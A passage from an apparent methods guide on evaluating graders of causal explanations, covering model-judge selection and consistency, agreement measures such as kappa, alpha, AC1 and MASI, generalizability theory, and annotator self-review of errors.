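Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if graders make no errors, nobody can work out θ from O unless the form has an option for every response set. Their model assumes that all graders make errors at the same rate, and that people with the same response set choose from it in the same way on average. The second assumption could fail for explanations. A loan officer and a refused applicant might both find the same two verdicts reasonable, but tend to choose different ones when they have to pick one.

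This can mislead someone choosing a judge. Suppose the people in the example pick Yes nine times in ten when both verdicts seem reasonable. Judge A's response sets match theirs exactly, but it picks Yes only one time in ten in those cases. Judge B accepts only Yes as reasonable. The majority verdict is Yes for people, No for A and Yes for B, so B looks perfect and A looks useless. Response sets can be compared by squaring the difference between judge and people for each verdict and adding the squares. The total is 0 for A and (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.8)² = 0.68 for B, because B never accepts No, which 80% of people find reasonable.

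Guerdan and colleagues tested this with nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, which covered properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. They took ten ratings per item from each model, in both formats. For each measure of agreement with people, they picked the judge that scored best and checked how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property is. The judges chosen by the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. In one of their examples, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice.

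An earlier version of the paper compared eight models. On a task about whether summaries were fluent, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries people would call fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. The models also differed in how they handled doubt. When a model picked "not fluent", the chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the model.

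The 31% is a worst case, and on some tasks the usual method picked the right judge. The existing data had only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values. The experiments therefore show how large the loss could be, but they don't measure it with real graders' response sets.

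Someone who already has a set of forced choices doesn't have to start again. In these experiments, collecting both formats for about 100 ratings and using them to estimate F worked almost as well as knowing F exactly. Response sets may be easier for graders when there are only two verdicts, since graders don't have to pick one in a close case. With many options, response sets probably take longer, because the grader has to consider each one. Guerdan and colleagues didn't measure either effect.

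### Running the same judge again

People rarely grade the same item twice, but a model judge is easy to rerun, and its grade often changes. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each. The most consistent models gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

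Choosing between two answers isn't always more consistent than scoring them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The judges gave the same verdict every time on about 30% of the pairs, but on one pair no verdict got more than 44% of the votes. Yagubyan also changed the order of the two answers between runs, and one judge favoured the answer shown first, so some of the variation may come from order rather than chance.

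Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that a judge's steadiness depends on the task as well as the model. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, their steadiest judge gave the same verdict on all three runs only 61.3% of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores on all three runs for 94% of items when grading how misaligned other models' answers were. That test set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0, while Girrbach and colleagues used 0.7. Lowering the temperature makes a judge steadier, although Yagubyan still found some changes at 0.

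A steady judge can still be wrong. The Claude Haiku scores agreed only moderately with another judge's (Krippendorff's alpha = .627, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). None of these studies graded causal explanations, and most of the judges they tested are weaker than models now available, so anyone who uses a judge for this purpose should measure its steadiness for themselves.

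### Ties and invented winners

Model judges tend to give high scores, which makes it hard to tell good answers from better ones. Girrbach and colleagues looked at pairs of responses where GPT-4 had preferred one. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave the preferred response a higher score in only 50.1% of pairs and an equal or higher score in 92.6%, so it tied more than 40% of them. A ten-point scale reduced ties to 27%.

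One solution is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, instead of using the single score it prints. If a model gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the weighted score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. This breaks many of the ties and removes the randomness of sampling. It raised average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points, but it needs access to the model's probabilities, and it did badly with one judge that didn't follow the prompt.

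Asking judges to pick a winner creates the opposite problem. When Yagubyan's two judges scored the answers separately, the average gaps within a pair were only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet the same judges often picked a winner when they saw both answers together. If two explanations name different causes that both pass, the right result is a tie, and picking a winner adds a preference that isn't in the answer key. The separate fields in the form reduce this problem somewhat, because the judge first has to say what is wrong with the losing explanation.

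### What repeats don't fix

Having a model judge grade the same answer several times averages out its random variation, but doesn't change how strict it is or how it interprets the instructions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured these effects separately by having 12 models grade 977 Portuguese school essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All 12 models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores, between .47 and .56. But on average, the most lenient model graded 30 points higher than people did, and the strictest graded 189 points lower.

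Sunkavalli's figures make it possible to compare ways of spending ten runs. Differences between judges, both in general and on particular essays, have a variance of about 7,764, while repeated runs of the same judge have a variance of 1,877. The variance of an average grade is therefore

7,764 ÷ models + 1,877 ÷ (models × runs per model)

The square root of this is the typical distance between the grade and the average grade all possible judges would give, if the 12 models are a fair sample of those judges.

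| Plan | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| One model, one run | 98 points |
| One model, ten runs | 89 points |
| Ten models, one run each | 31 points |

Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab that had models score failures in AI coding sessions, also found that averaging scores from different judges works better than running the same judge again.

Using more models still leaves any bias that they share. Eleven of the 12 judges were stricter than people, and the average judge was 88 points stricter, so even a very large panel would have marked too low. Correcting this takes items that people have graded as well. With ten such essays per judge, Sunkavalli cut the typical error from 191 points to 167 by shifting each judge's scores up or down. With 30 essays it fell to 162, and with 100 to 160. What remained was mostly disagreement about particular essays, which no single adjustment can remove.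 (The human grades had errors of their own.)

When grades are only pass or fail, an evaluator can't shift a judge's scores to correct for strictness, but can still check how strict it is by comparing its pass rate with people's on the same explanations. In the essay study, with a pass mark of 600, one of the strictest judges would have failed 56% of all essays when people had passed them. After correction with 100 human-graded essays, this share fell to 10%, but the judge now passed another 16% that people had failed. That is still too many errors for a judge to decide individual cases alone.

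The wording of the prompt also affects the grades. Yagubyan rewrote the instructions without changing their meaning, and the majority verdict changed in a quarter of cases. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese instructions, the order of the judges from lenient to strict stayed much the same, but it changed a lot when the instructions for a set of English essays were reworded. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends trying several wordings before comparing a judge with people. A judge passes its test if the variation in quality among items with the same rating changes by less than 10% between wordings.

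Model updates can have a similar effect. Strictness changed by 19 to 133 points in all five of Sunkavalli's comparisons between an older and a newer model. One model also became unavailable during the study. Evaluators should record the judge's exact version and regrade a fixed set of items whenever the version changes. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but the smallest change took about 100.

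Sending a judge one field of the form at a time can also reduce the *halo effect*, in which a good overall impression raises all the scores a judge gives in one reply. In Sunkavalli's test, asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved this effect overall and reduced it for five of the six models. A judge asked only whether an explanation's cause made the difference may be less likely to answer yes just because the explanation is fluent.

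### When every copy assumes the same foil

Repeated runs are least useful when the question is ambiguous. The earlier comparison of models with readers suggested that a model may pick the same foil nearly every time even when people are split. Suppose 60% of readers think Ana is comparing herself with Ben and 40% think she means last year. A judge that always uses Ben as the foil will reject "your debt is too high" in all 50 runs. Its flip rate is zero, so the result looks certain, but the explanation is correct for the 40% of readers who think she means last year.

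Using several models helps only if they assume different foils, and they may not. None of the studies above recorded which foil a judge assumed, so they can't show how often models assume the same one. With the foil field, an evaluator can check for this by comparing the judges' entries with those of human graders before looking at any verdicts.

The simplest remedy is to put the foil in the judge's instructions. If the question allows several foils, the evaluator can run the judge once for each and keep the results separate. For Ana's question, this gives two useful grades instead of the same grade 50 times.

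Stating the foil doesn't guarantee that a judge will use it. To test this, an evaluator can give the judge the same explanation twice with different foils. "Your debt is too high" should fail when the foil is Ben and pass when the foil is last year. A judge that gives both the same grade is probably checking only whether the debt is real. Such pairs take little effort to write, and they test whether the judge uses the foil, which is the most important part of its job here.

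### How many graders, repeats and items

The precision of an overall score depends mainly on the number of items. If a system's true pass rate is about 50%, the 95% margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points with 50 items, 7 with 200 and 3.5 with 800. Rerunning a judge doesn't shrink this margin, since it adds no new questions. The judge also adds some uncertainty. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public services, used one judge to score 200 items per task ten times. The uncertainty from the judge alone was about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

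For a fixed budget, more items usually improve an overall score more than extra graders do. The variance of the average is

item variance ÷ items + grader variance ÷ (items × graders per item)

With 1,000 grades, grader disagreement adds the same variance to the average score whether the evaluator uses 1,000 items with one grader each or 200 items with five. Differences between items add one-fifth as much variance with 1,000 items as with 200. This assumes that the grades come from many people, since one strict grader who marked everything would bias the whole score. Some items still need several grades, because a single grade per item can't show whether graders disagree.

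How many graders those items need depends on how divided people are. If 80% of all possible graders would accept an explanation, a majority of five graders will accept it 94% of the time. If only 60% would, five graders will match the overall majority 68% of the time, and 25 graders about 85%. On close items, reporting the share who accepted is better than adding graders until there is a clear winner. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one to three ratings per item were too few to choose a judge well when the form had no option for some response sets. One rating per item on a form with an option for every response set worked as well as three on a form without them.

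The number of times a model judge should be run seems to depend on how similar the answers are in quality. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality and found that it took 11 runs on average to match the majority of 50 runs with 95% probability, and 15 for the least stable pairs. In Sunkavalli's study, where the essays ranged from weak to strong, one or two runs were enough to make a judge's scores consistent. Explanations that name different true causes are probably more like Yagubyan's answers, so a pilot to determine the number of runs is worthwhile.

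The numbers below are reasonable starting points based on these results, though nobody has tested them on why-questions.

| What to decide | Start with | Use more if |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 200 | The systems' pass rates are within about 10 points of each other |
| Human graders per item, foil stated | 3 to 5 | Many items turn out to be close |
| Human graders per item, foil not stated | 10 or more | The share choosing each foil will affect the score |
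| Runs of each model judge | 10 on a pilot of 30 items, then 1 to 3 | Verdicts often change in the pilot; then use 11 to 15 |
| Different model judges | 3, from different developers | Their pass rates differ widely |
| Items graded by both people and model judges | 100 | The evaluator needs to detect small changes in strictness |

An evaluator can save money by assigning a few graders to every item and adding more only where those graders disagree. The evaluator must set the rule for adding graders before grading starts and apply it to every system in the same way. Otherwise, they may be tempted to ask for more opinions only when a favoured system has failed.

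## Measuring how far graders agree

When several people or model judges grade the same explanations, agreement between them is evidence that the grades are *reliable*, meaning that other graders following the same instructions would give similar ones. It is not evidence that the grades are *valid*, meaning correct. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two observers of an event can share a prejudice and agree on a false account. In the invented loan case, two graders who misread Ben's debt as lower than Ana's will both wrongly accept "your debt is too high".

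Low agreement is still a useful warning that some graders may be making mistakes, the instructions may be unclear, or the question may be ambiguous. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) notes that high agreement can be easy to reach if the instructions are too simple. Graders who accept any true cause will agree most of the time, but they will pass explanations that don't answer the question.

Agreement shows reliability only if the graders worked independently. According to Artstein and Poesio, Klaus Krippendorff, who developed one of the main measures of agreement, requires fixed written instructions, a clear rule for choosing graders, and no discussion between them. If graders do discuss the hard cases, the evaluator should measure agreement on the grades they gave beforehand. Repeated runs of one model judge don't count as independent graders, because they share the same tendencies.

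### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two graders agree, but some of that agreement is due to chance. Two graders who choose at random between two options will agree half the time. If each of them accepts 95% of explanations at random, they will agree on 90.5%, because 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Chance-corrected measures adjust for the agreement expected from random grading.

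*Cohen's kappa* is the best-known measure for two graders:

kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the two graders agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each grader used every option at the same rate as before but assigned the options to items at random. To find it, we multiply the two graders' rates for each option and add up the products. The top of the fraction is how much their agreement exceeds chance, and the bottom is the most it could exceed chance. Kappa is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often.

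*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two grades of the same item. Dₑ is the average distance between any two grades, whatever their item or grader. For pass-or-fail grades, the distance is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't. For scores out of five, it can be the squared difference, so that a 1 and a 5 are 16 times as far apart as a 4 and a 5.

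Alpha works with any number of graders and allows for missing grades. An evaluator who adds graders only to contested items should still calculate alpha from the graders assigned to every item. Otherwise the contested items count for more and lower alpha.

The two measures also define chance differently. Suppose a lenient grader accepts 80 of 100 explanations, and a strict one accepts 40 of those 80 and no others. They agree on 60. Kappa uses each grader's own acceptance rate, so it expects 44% agreement and comes to .29. Alpha pools all 200 grades, expects more agreement, and comes to .17. (James describes the two as equivalent for two graders with complete data, but alpha is closer to an older measure, Scott's pi.)

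Artstein and Poesio recommend pooled measures like alpha for judging a grading procedure that other people will use, because differences in strictness between graders make the results harder to reproduce. They think kappa is a better guide to how far to trust the grades on which two people agree. If an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst both recommend buying, for example, that is better evidence than the same advice from two optimists. In practice the two measures usually give similar values, and the difference shrinks as the number of graders grows.

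### An example with 100 events

The following numbers are invented. Two graders each read 100 why-questions that don't state a foil. Each question asks about a different event with two true causes, A and B. Each grader first records the foil they think the asker has in mind, then names the cause that answers the question. Both graders name A for 30 events and B for another 30. The first grader names A and the second names B for 20 events, and the reverse happens for the last 20.

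The graders agree on 60% of the events. Each names A half the time, so they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.20. Alpha is almost the same. By most conventions this is poor agreement, and an evaluator who saw only this figure might retrain the graders or discard the grades.

The foils they recorded give a different picture.

| Events | Both name A | Both name B | They differ | Agreement | Kappa |
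|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 60% | .20 |
| Same foil (64) | 30 | 30 | 4 | 94% | .875 |
| Different foils (36) | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0% | −1 |

When the graders assumed the same foil, they nearly always named the same cause. Only 4 of their 40 disagreements occurred in those cases. In the other 36, they assumed different foils and so were answering different questions. Stating the foil would help prevent such disagreements, but more training in how to test causes probably would not help much.

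For the 36 questions where the graders differ in both foil and cause, each answer still needs to be checked against its own foil. Suppose one of the questions is Ana's, cause A is her debt and cause B is her short credit history. A grader who takes Ben as the foil should name the credit history, and one who takes last year as the foil should name the debt. If they swap causes, they still differ in both foil and cause, but both are wrong. A table of agreement can't distinguish this from a case where both are right.

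Two real graders with different foils will sometimes name the same cause, and the evaluator should check those cases too. If both graders name Ana's debt, the one who was thinking of Ben has made a mistake that their agreement hides.

The split is fair only because the graders recorded their foils before they chose a cause. The evaluator should also report both values of kappa, because the .875 alone would hide that the graders understood more than a third of the questions differently. Separate agreement figures for foil, truth and difference likewise show where graders disagree, which a single figure for the verdict doesn't.

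A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about .01 to .39 for the first kappa and about .76 to .99 for the second. James recommends reporting such intervals because an estimate alone looks more precise than it is. Showing that kappa is above zero isn't enough, since that means only that the graders agreed more often than they would by chance.

### When an answer is a set of causes

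When graders may name several causes or record every verdict they find reasonable, each answer is a set. Kappa treats any two different sets as a complete disagreement, so it scores {credit history} and {credit history, debt} the same as {credit history} and {postcode}.

Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, discusses a distance that gives partial credit when two sets partly match. MASI multiplies two numbers to get their similarity. The first is the number of members the sets share divided by the number of distinct members across both. The second is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap in some other way, and 0 if they share nothing. The distance is 1 minus the similarity.

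The sets {credit history} and {credit history, debt} share one member out of two, and the second contains the first. Their similarity is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, so their distance is 2/3. Checking the formula matters when comparing published figures, because Artstein and Poesio print a version that multiplies two distances instead of two similarities, which gives a distance of 1/6 for the same pair.

MASI doesn't correct for chance. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, simulated graders who chose labels at random. When each label had an 80% chance of selection, the average similarity was .79, which looks like good agreement. When the chance was 20%, it was .35. To correct for chance, an evaluator can use MASI as the distance in alpha. If two grades of the same item are 0.4 apart on average, and two grades from the whole pool are 0.8 apart, alpha is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = .5.

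Another method treats each possible cause as a separate yes-or-no decision. For Ana, a grader decides about income, credit history and debt, so the two sets above agree on two decisions out of three. This method counts leaving out the same cause as agreement, which makes sense if the graders considered every cause. But if the form also lists seven causes that nobody would choose, such as the weather, the same two sets agree on nine decisions out of ten.

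Menzner and Leidner show how much this matters with an example in which three people labelled four sentences from news articles, using a list of 31 kinds of bias. The three agreed on 91% of the decisions, mostly about which labels did not apply. Dropping the 20 labels that nobody had used cut this to 76%. A chance correction like alpha's gave .23 with or without those labels. Four sentences are too few to judge the annotators, but the arithmetic would work the same way on a larger set.

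None of these distances accounts for the foil. If one grader names credit history because they are thinking of Ben, and another names debt because they are thinking of last year, MASI gives their answers the maximum distance. The evaluator has to separate the items by foil first, as in the example with 100 events.

### When graders accept nearly everything

Kappa can be very low even when graders agree on almost every item. Suppose two graders both accept 90 of 100 explanations, and each rejects a different 5 of the remaining 10. They agree on 90% of the explanations, but because each accepts 95%, they would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about −0.05.

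Researchers call this the kappa paradox, and it appears in current work on language models. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports ratings of legal issues that a system extracted from court judgments. On one measure of quality, the ratings matched 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −.11. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of model judges, omits kappa because one answer was deliberately much more common than the other in its validation sets. It instead reports raw agreement, Gwet's AC1, and PABAK, which assumes that chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is 50%.

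Kilem Gwet assumes that graders are certain about some items and guess on the rest, as if by flipping a coin. Agreement by chance can then happen only when somebody guesses. Nobody can observe how often that is, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the verdicts are divided, on the view that an even split may be a sign of guessing. If π is the average share of items that the two graders accept, the formula is

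AC1 = (Pₒ − γ) ÷ (1 − γ), where γ = 2π(1 − π)

In the example, π is 0.95 and γ is 0.095, so AC1 is about .89. Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, prefer AC1 because it stays close to the percentage of agreement. Four pairs of raters in their study agreed on one diagnosis, schizoid personality disorder, between 88% and 100% of the time. The lowest kappa was .565 and the lowest AC1 was .757. (Gwet was one of the paper's four authors.)

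Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that γ is the rate at which two independent graders would *disagree* if both accepted a share π of the items. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, whereas kappa compares it with expected agreement. As verdicts become more one-sided, chance agreement rises, so the same percentage of agreement should count for less. Kappa falls accordingly, but AC1 rises. In their example, two graders each accept 90% of the items and agree on 80%, the least agreement possible at those rates, yet AC1 is .76.

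The 90 joint acceptances above are also the fewest possible for two graders who each accept 95 of 100 explanations. The table compares that case with two others that have the same percentage agreement.

| Both accept | They differ | Both reject | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | When one rejects, how often the other does too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | −.05 | .89 | 0% |
| 85 | 10 | 5 | 90% | .44 | .88 | 50% |
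| 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | .80 | .80 | 90% |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, the graders agree much more on which explanations to reject. Kappa rises with this agreement, while AC1 falls slightly. Kappa is more useful for grading explanations because graders are needed to catch bad ones, and those in the top row have given no evidence that they can.

Graders who accept nearly every explanation may still be able to tell good ones from bad. If nearly all the explanations were good, competent graders would accept nearly all of them, leaving few rejections from which to calculate kappa. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than measures like kappa when one answer was rare and the sample was small. But their own simulations support the objection to AC1, because graders who chose labels at random got an AC1 of about .53 when each label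 had an 80% chance of selection. They recommend choosing the main measure in advance and using others to see how much the result depends on that choice.

A better sample helps more than a different formula. Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's advice that each answer should be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If graders reject 5% of explanations, that takes 2,000 items, because 0.05² × 2,000 = 5. If they reject 20%, it takes 125. An evaluator can therefore reduce the number of items needed by adding explanations with known faults, such as a true cause that doesn't answer the stated foil. Kappa then measures agreement on this mixture, which has more bad explanations than graders would normally see. The last column of the table is worth reporting in either case, because readers can understand it without knowing the formulas.

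### Finding out where disagreement comes from

Kappa and alpha measure how much graders disagree but don't separate the reasons. *Generalizability theory* separates them by dividing the variance in grades among its sources. The evaluator runs one study to estimate how much each source contributes, then calculates how reliable the grades would be with more graders, more items or different instructions.

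To include foils, each grader has to grade every explanation once for each foil. For explanations of loan refusals, the foils might be another applicant, the same applicant last year and the average applicant. Here are the possible sources of variance, with invented percentages for two sets of explanations.

| Source | What it means | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Some explanations get better grades overall | 20% | 20% |
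| Grader | Some graders are stricter overall | 5% | 5% |
| Foil | Some foils lead to better grades overall | 0% | 0% |
| Explanation × foil | An explanation suits one foil and not another | 50% | 10% |
| Explanation × grader | Graders differ about a particular explanation, whatever the foil | 10% | 50% |
| Grader × foil | A grader is stricter with some foils than with others | 0% | 0% |
| Remainder | Slips and everything else | 15% | 15% |

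The reliability of an average grade is

variance we want to measure ÷ (variance we want to measure + error variance)

Suppose the question doesn't state its foil and each grader picks one at random for each explanation. We can then measure only how good an explanation is across all the foils, which accounts for 20% of the variance. The error comes from the two interactions that involve explanations and from the remainder, which together make up 75% of the variance in both sets. Averaging over several graders divides this error by the number of graders. If the same people grade everything, their strictness adds no error because it shifts all the explanations' grades equally.

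If the question states the foil, we want to measure how well the explanation answers that foil, so the variance between explanation and foil becomes part of the measurement instead of error. This leaves 25% as error for set 1 and 65% for set 2.

| Graders | Foil not stated, either set | Foil stated, set 1 | Foil stated, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .21 | .74 | .32 |
| 5 | .57 | .93 | .70 |
| 10 | .73 | .97 | .82 |

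Stating the foil improves reliability as much as adding nine graders for set 1, but it helps only a little for set 2, where the evaluator needs more graders or clearer instructions for testing a cause. The two sets look identical when no foils are stated, so the evaluator can't know which remedy to choose until graders have tried several foils on the same explanations, which they can do in a pilot with some of the items.

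But if ten graders all assume the same unstated foil for set 1, as copies of one model judge might, the 50% doesn't shrink, and reliability across the foils is only .28. Kappa wouldn't reveal the problem, because the graders would agree closely with each other.

These calculations leave out differences in graders' strictness, which is fine for ranking explanations but not for applying a pass mark. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which treats models and prompts as sources of variance, defines a relative coefficient for ranking and an absolute one for pass marks. With one grader and a stated foil, including the 5% of variance due to strictness lowers the coefficient for set 1 from .74 to .70.

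Other researchers have recently applied the theory to model judges. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) analyses essay scores from two human raters and seven AI raters separately, with writers, tasks and raters as sources of variance. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) proposes adding the wording of the scoring instructions as a source. Rerunning one judge with the same wording can't reveal this variance. In 200 simulated studies, each with 210 responses and three wordings, the method recovered the right amount of variance on average.

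The shares of variance depend heavily on which items the study includes. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) breaks down the variance in scores that model judges gave across several languages. For translations, language accounted for 32.5% and the choice of judge for 0.6%. After excluding the only dataset with translations by actual systems of varying quality, language accounted for 3.0% and the judge for 4.8%. The interaction between judge and prompting method was larger than either, at 11.4%, so a prompt that works well for one judge may not suit another. Similarly, an estimate of the role of foils based on loan refusals may not hold for famines.

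### Why a fixed cut-off doesn't work

Many researchers treat .80 as good agreement and .67 as enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio trace these figures to a 1980 book by Krippendorff, who proposed the lower one very cautiously and later called even .80 "a pretty low standard". According to a 2002 textbook, only values of .90 or more would satisfy everyone. Another common scale, by Landis and Koch, calls anything from .61 to .80 "substantial", including a kappa of .65, which is too low for even tentative conclusions by the .67 standard. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

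A cut-off also makes sense only if a value means the same thing in every study. In the table of accepted and rejected explanations, 90% agreement gave a kappa of −.05, .44 or .80, depending on how many explanations the graders rejected. Alpha also depends on how researchers measure the distance between two answers. When Artstein and Poesio asked people to mark which stretch of a dialogue a word like "that" referred to, alpha for the same annotations ranged from .122 to .998 across different distance measures.

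Some measures can pass a cut-off however much the graders disagree. In the example with 31 kinds of bias, AC1 was .90. Menzner and Leidner calculate that, given how often the three people used each label, AC1 could not have been lower than .83, so any result would have met a cut-off of .80.

An evaluator who required agreement of at least .67 would reject the grades for the 100 events at .20 but accept them at .875 after separating the foils, even though no grade had changed. The confidence interval for .875 extends below .80, so an evaluator who required .80 couldn't be sure that the grades passed.

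Artstein and Poesio say that in their experience only agreement values above .80 ensured annotations of reasonable quality, and they would choose that cut-off if they had to pick one. But they doubt that a single cut-off suits every purpose, and note that researchers have built useful collections of texts with values around .70. Passonneau likewise argues that the agreement needed depends on how the data will be used. If an evaluator averages 800 grades to compare two systems, random disagreement mostly cancels out. The same amount of disagreement would be unacceptable if each grade decided one person's complaint about a refused loan.

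The pattern of disagreement can matter more than the amount. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which machine-learning programs learned well from very noisy labels if the disagreements were random, but had trouble with highly consistent labels if the disagreements followed a pattern. Average scores have a similar weakness, because if graders tend to assume the foil that suits one system's explanations, that system will gain on every question where they do so. A high kappa won't reveal this advantage.

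## Telling error from legitimate disagreement

Agreement figures can't separate errors from legitimate disagreements. One way to tell them apart is to have graders write a reason for each verdict and review both later, since people often recognise their own mistakes.

### Asking graders to check their own answers

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to natural language inference. In this task, an annotator reads two statements, assumes the first is true, and decides whether the second is then true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Annotators often choose different labels, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes by mistake.

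Four annotators labelled 500 items. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote one sentence to explain each label they chose, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs for each item, including their own, without annotators' names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which produced 7,732 judgments, four for each pair.

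Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. They also recorded which explanations at least two of the other three annotators accepted. They measured agreement with alpha, using the MASI distance, which gives partial credit when sets of labels partly match.

| Explanations kept | Number | Labels per item | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
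| All | 1,933 | 1.76 | .35 |
| Accepted by the person who wrote them | 1,712 | 1.50 | .50 |
| Accepted by most of the other annotators | 1,601 | 1.28 | .69 |

An average of 1.28 labels per item remained even in the third row, so some of the disagreement persisted after the annotators had read each other's reasons. This is more informative than the rise in alpha. Dropping the labels that most people reject should leave labels that people agree on, so the rise is not strong evidence that the method works.

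After people checked their own work, the number of labels, counting each label once per item, fell from 878 to 749. So 129 labels (15%) were errors by the definition above. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 items (37.6%). Since 188 is more than 129, this count must include items where one person withdrew an explanation but someone else still stood by the same label. Both rates are probably higher than usual, because all the items came from a collection in which people had already disagreed.

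### One item step by step

In the first statement of one item, a newspaper's price for preprints, such as advertising inserts, might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each. In the second, they can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Who gave it | Reason | Does the author still accept it? | Other annotators who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Annotator 4 | It is five dollars for a piece of newspaper | No | 0 of 3 |
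| Neutral | Annotators 1 and 3 | The text doesn't say how high the price can be | Yes, both | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | Annotator 2 | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | No | 2 of 3 |

Before the second round, all three possible labels had some support. Afterwards only "neutral" was left, which seems correct because the lowest price doesn't determine the highest. Annotator 2 probably noticed this when reading the other explanations. Two colleagues still accepted the "contradiction" label, so a majority vote would have kept it even though the annotator who proposed it had withdrawn it.

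Other errors are simpler. In an item about Jesuits in Asia, one annotator chose "entailment" and explained it with a remark about a speaker who doesn't understand, which seems to belong to a different item. All four annotators rejected it, including the one who wrote it.

### What a second look misses

A grader who misunderstands the task will usually still misunderstand it a month later. For example, a grader who thinks any true cause answers a why-question will accept "your debt is too high" as a reason the lender refused Ana and approved Ben. They will accept it again on a second reading, so the definition above does not count this as an error.

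Asking the other graders doesn't fully solve the problem, because the majority can reject a correct minority. Among the explanations for "neutral", 153 failed at least one of the two checks. In 92 of these cases, the person who wrote the explanation stood by it, but most of their colleagues did not accept it. Some of those 92 may be sincere mistakes and others may be good readings that the colleagues missed, but the judgments alone don't show which are which.

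People can also withdraw a correct answer. The annotators judged their own explanations while looking at everyone else's, so they could see when nobody had agreed with them. Leaving out the names reduces the social pressure but doesn't hide the lack of agreement. To limit this influence, an evaluator could ask graders to recheck their own answers alone before showing them the others.

When graders review their verdicts on explanations, they should see the foil they originally recorded. Without it, a grader who rereads "not acceptable" may imagine a different comparison and withdraw a verdict that was right.

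### Using language models for the second look

Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tried using language models for both rounds on the same 500 items. Four models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote explanations for each possible label, then scored from 0 to 1 how well explanations supported their labels. A label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold.

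The models could decline to explain a label that made no sense, but they rarely did. Three of them explained all three labels for every item, and the fourth averaged 2.87 labels per item, compared with 1.76 for people. If a model judge can justify any grade, its justification for a particular grade is little evidence that the grade is correct.

The scoring step removed some of the excess. Models gave an explanation a high score when they saw it alone and a lower one when they saw it next to the alternatives. Zuo and colleagues then ranked the human labels from most to least suspicious and checked how many of the top 100 were errors that the human annotators had identified in their own work. The best setup, in which Llama 3.3 70B saw explanations from all four models, found 31. Random ranking would find about 15, and an older method that uses no explanations found about 24. Several setups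 with the smaller models did no better than chance. All four models are now old, so a current one might do much better.

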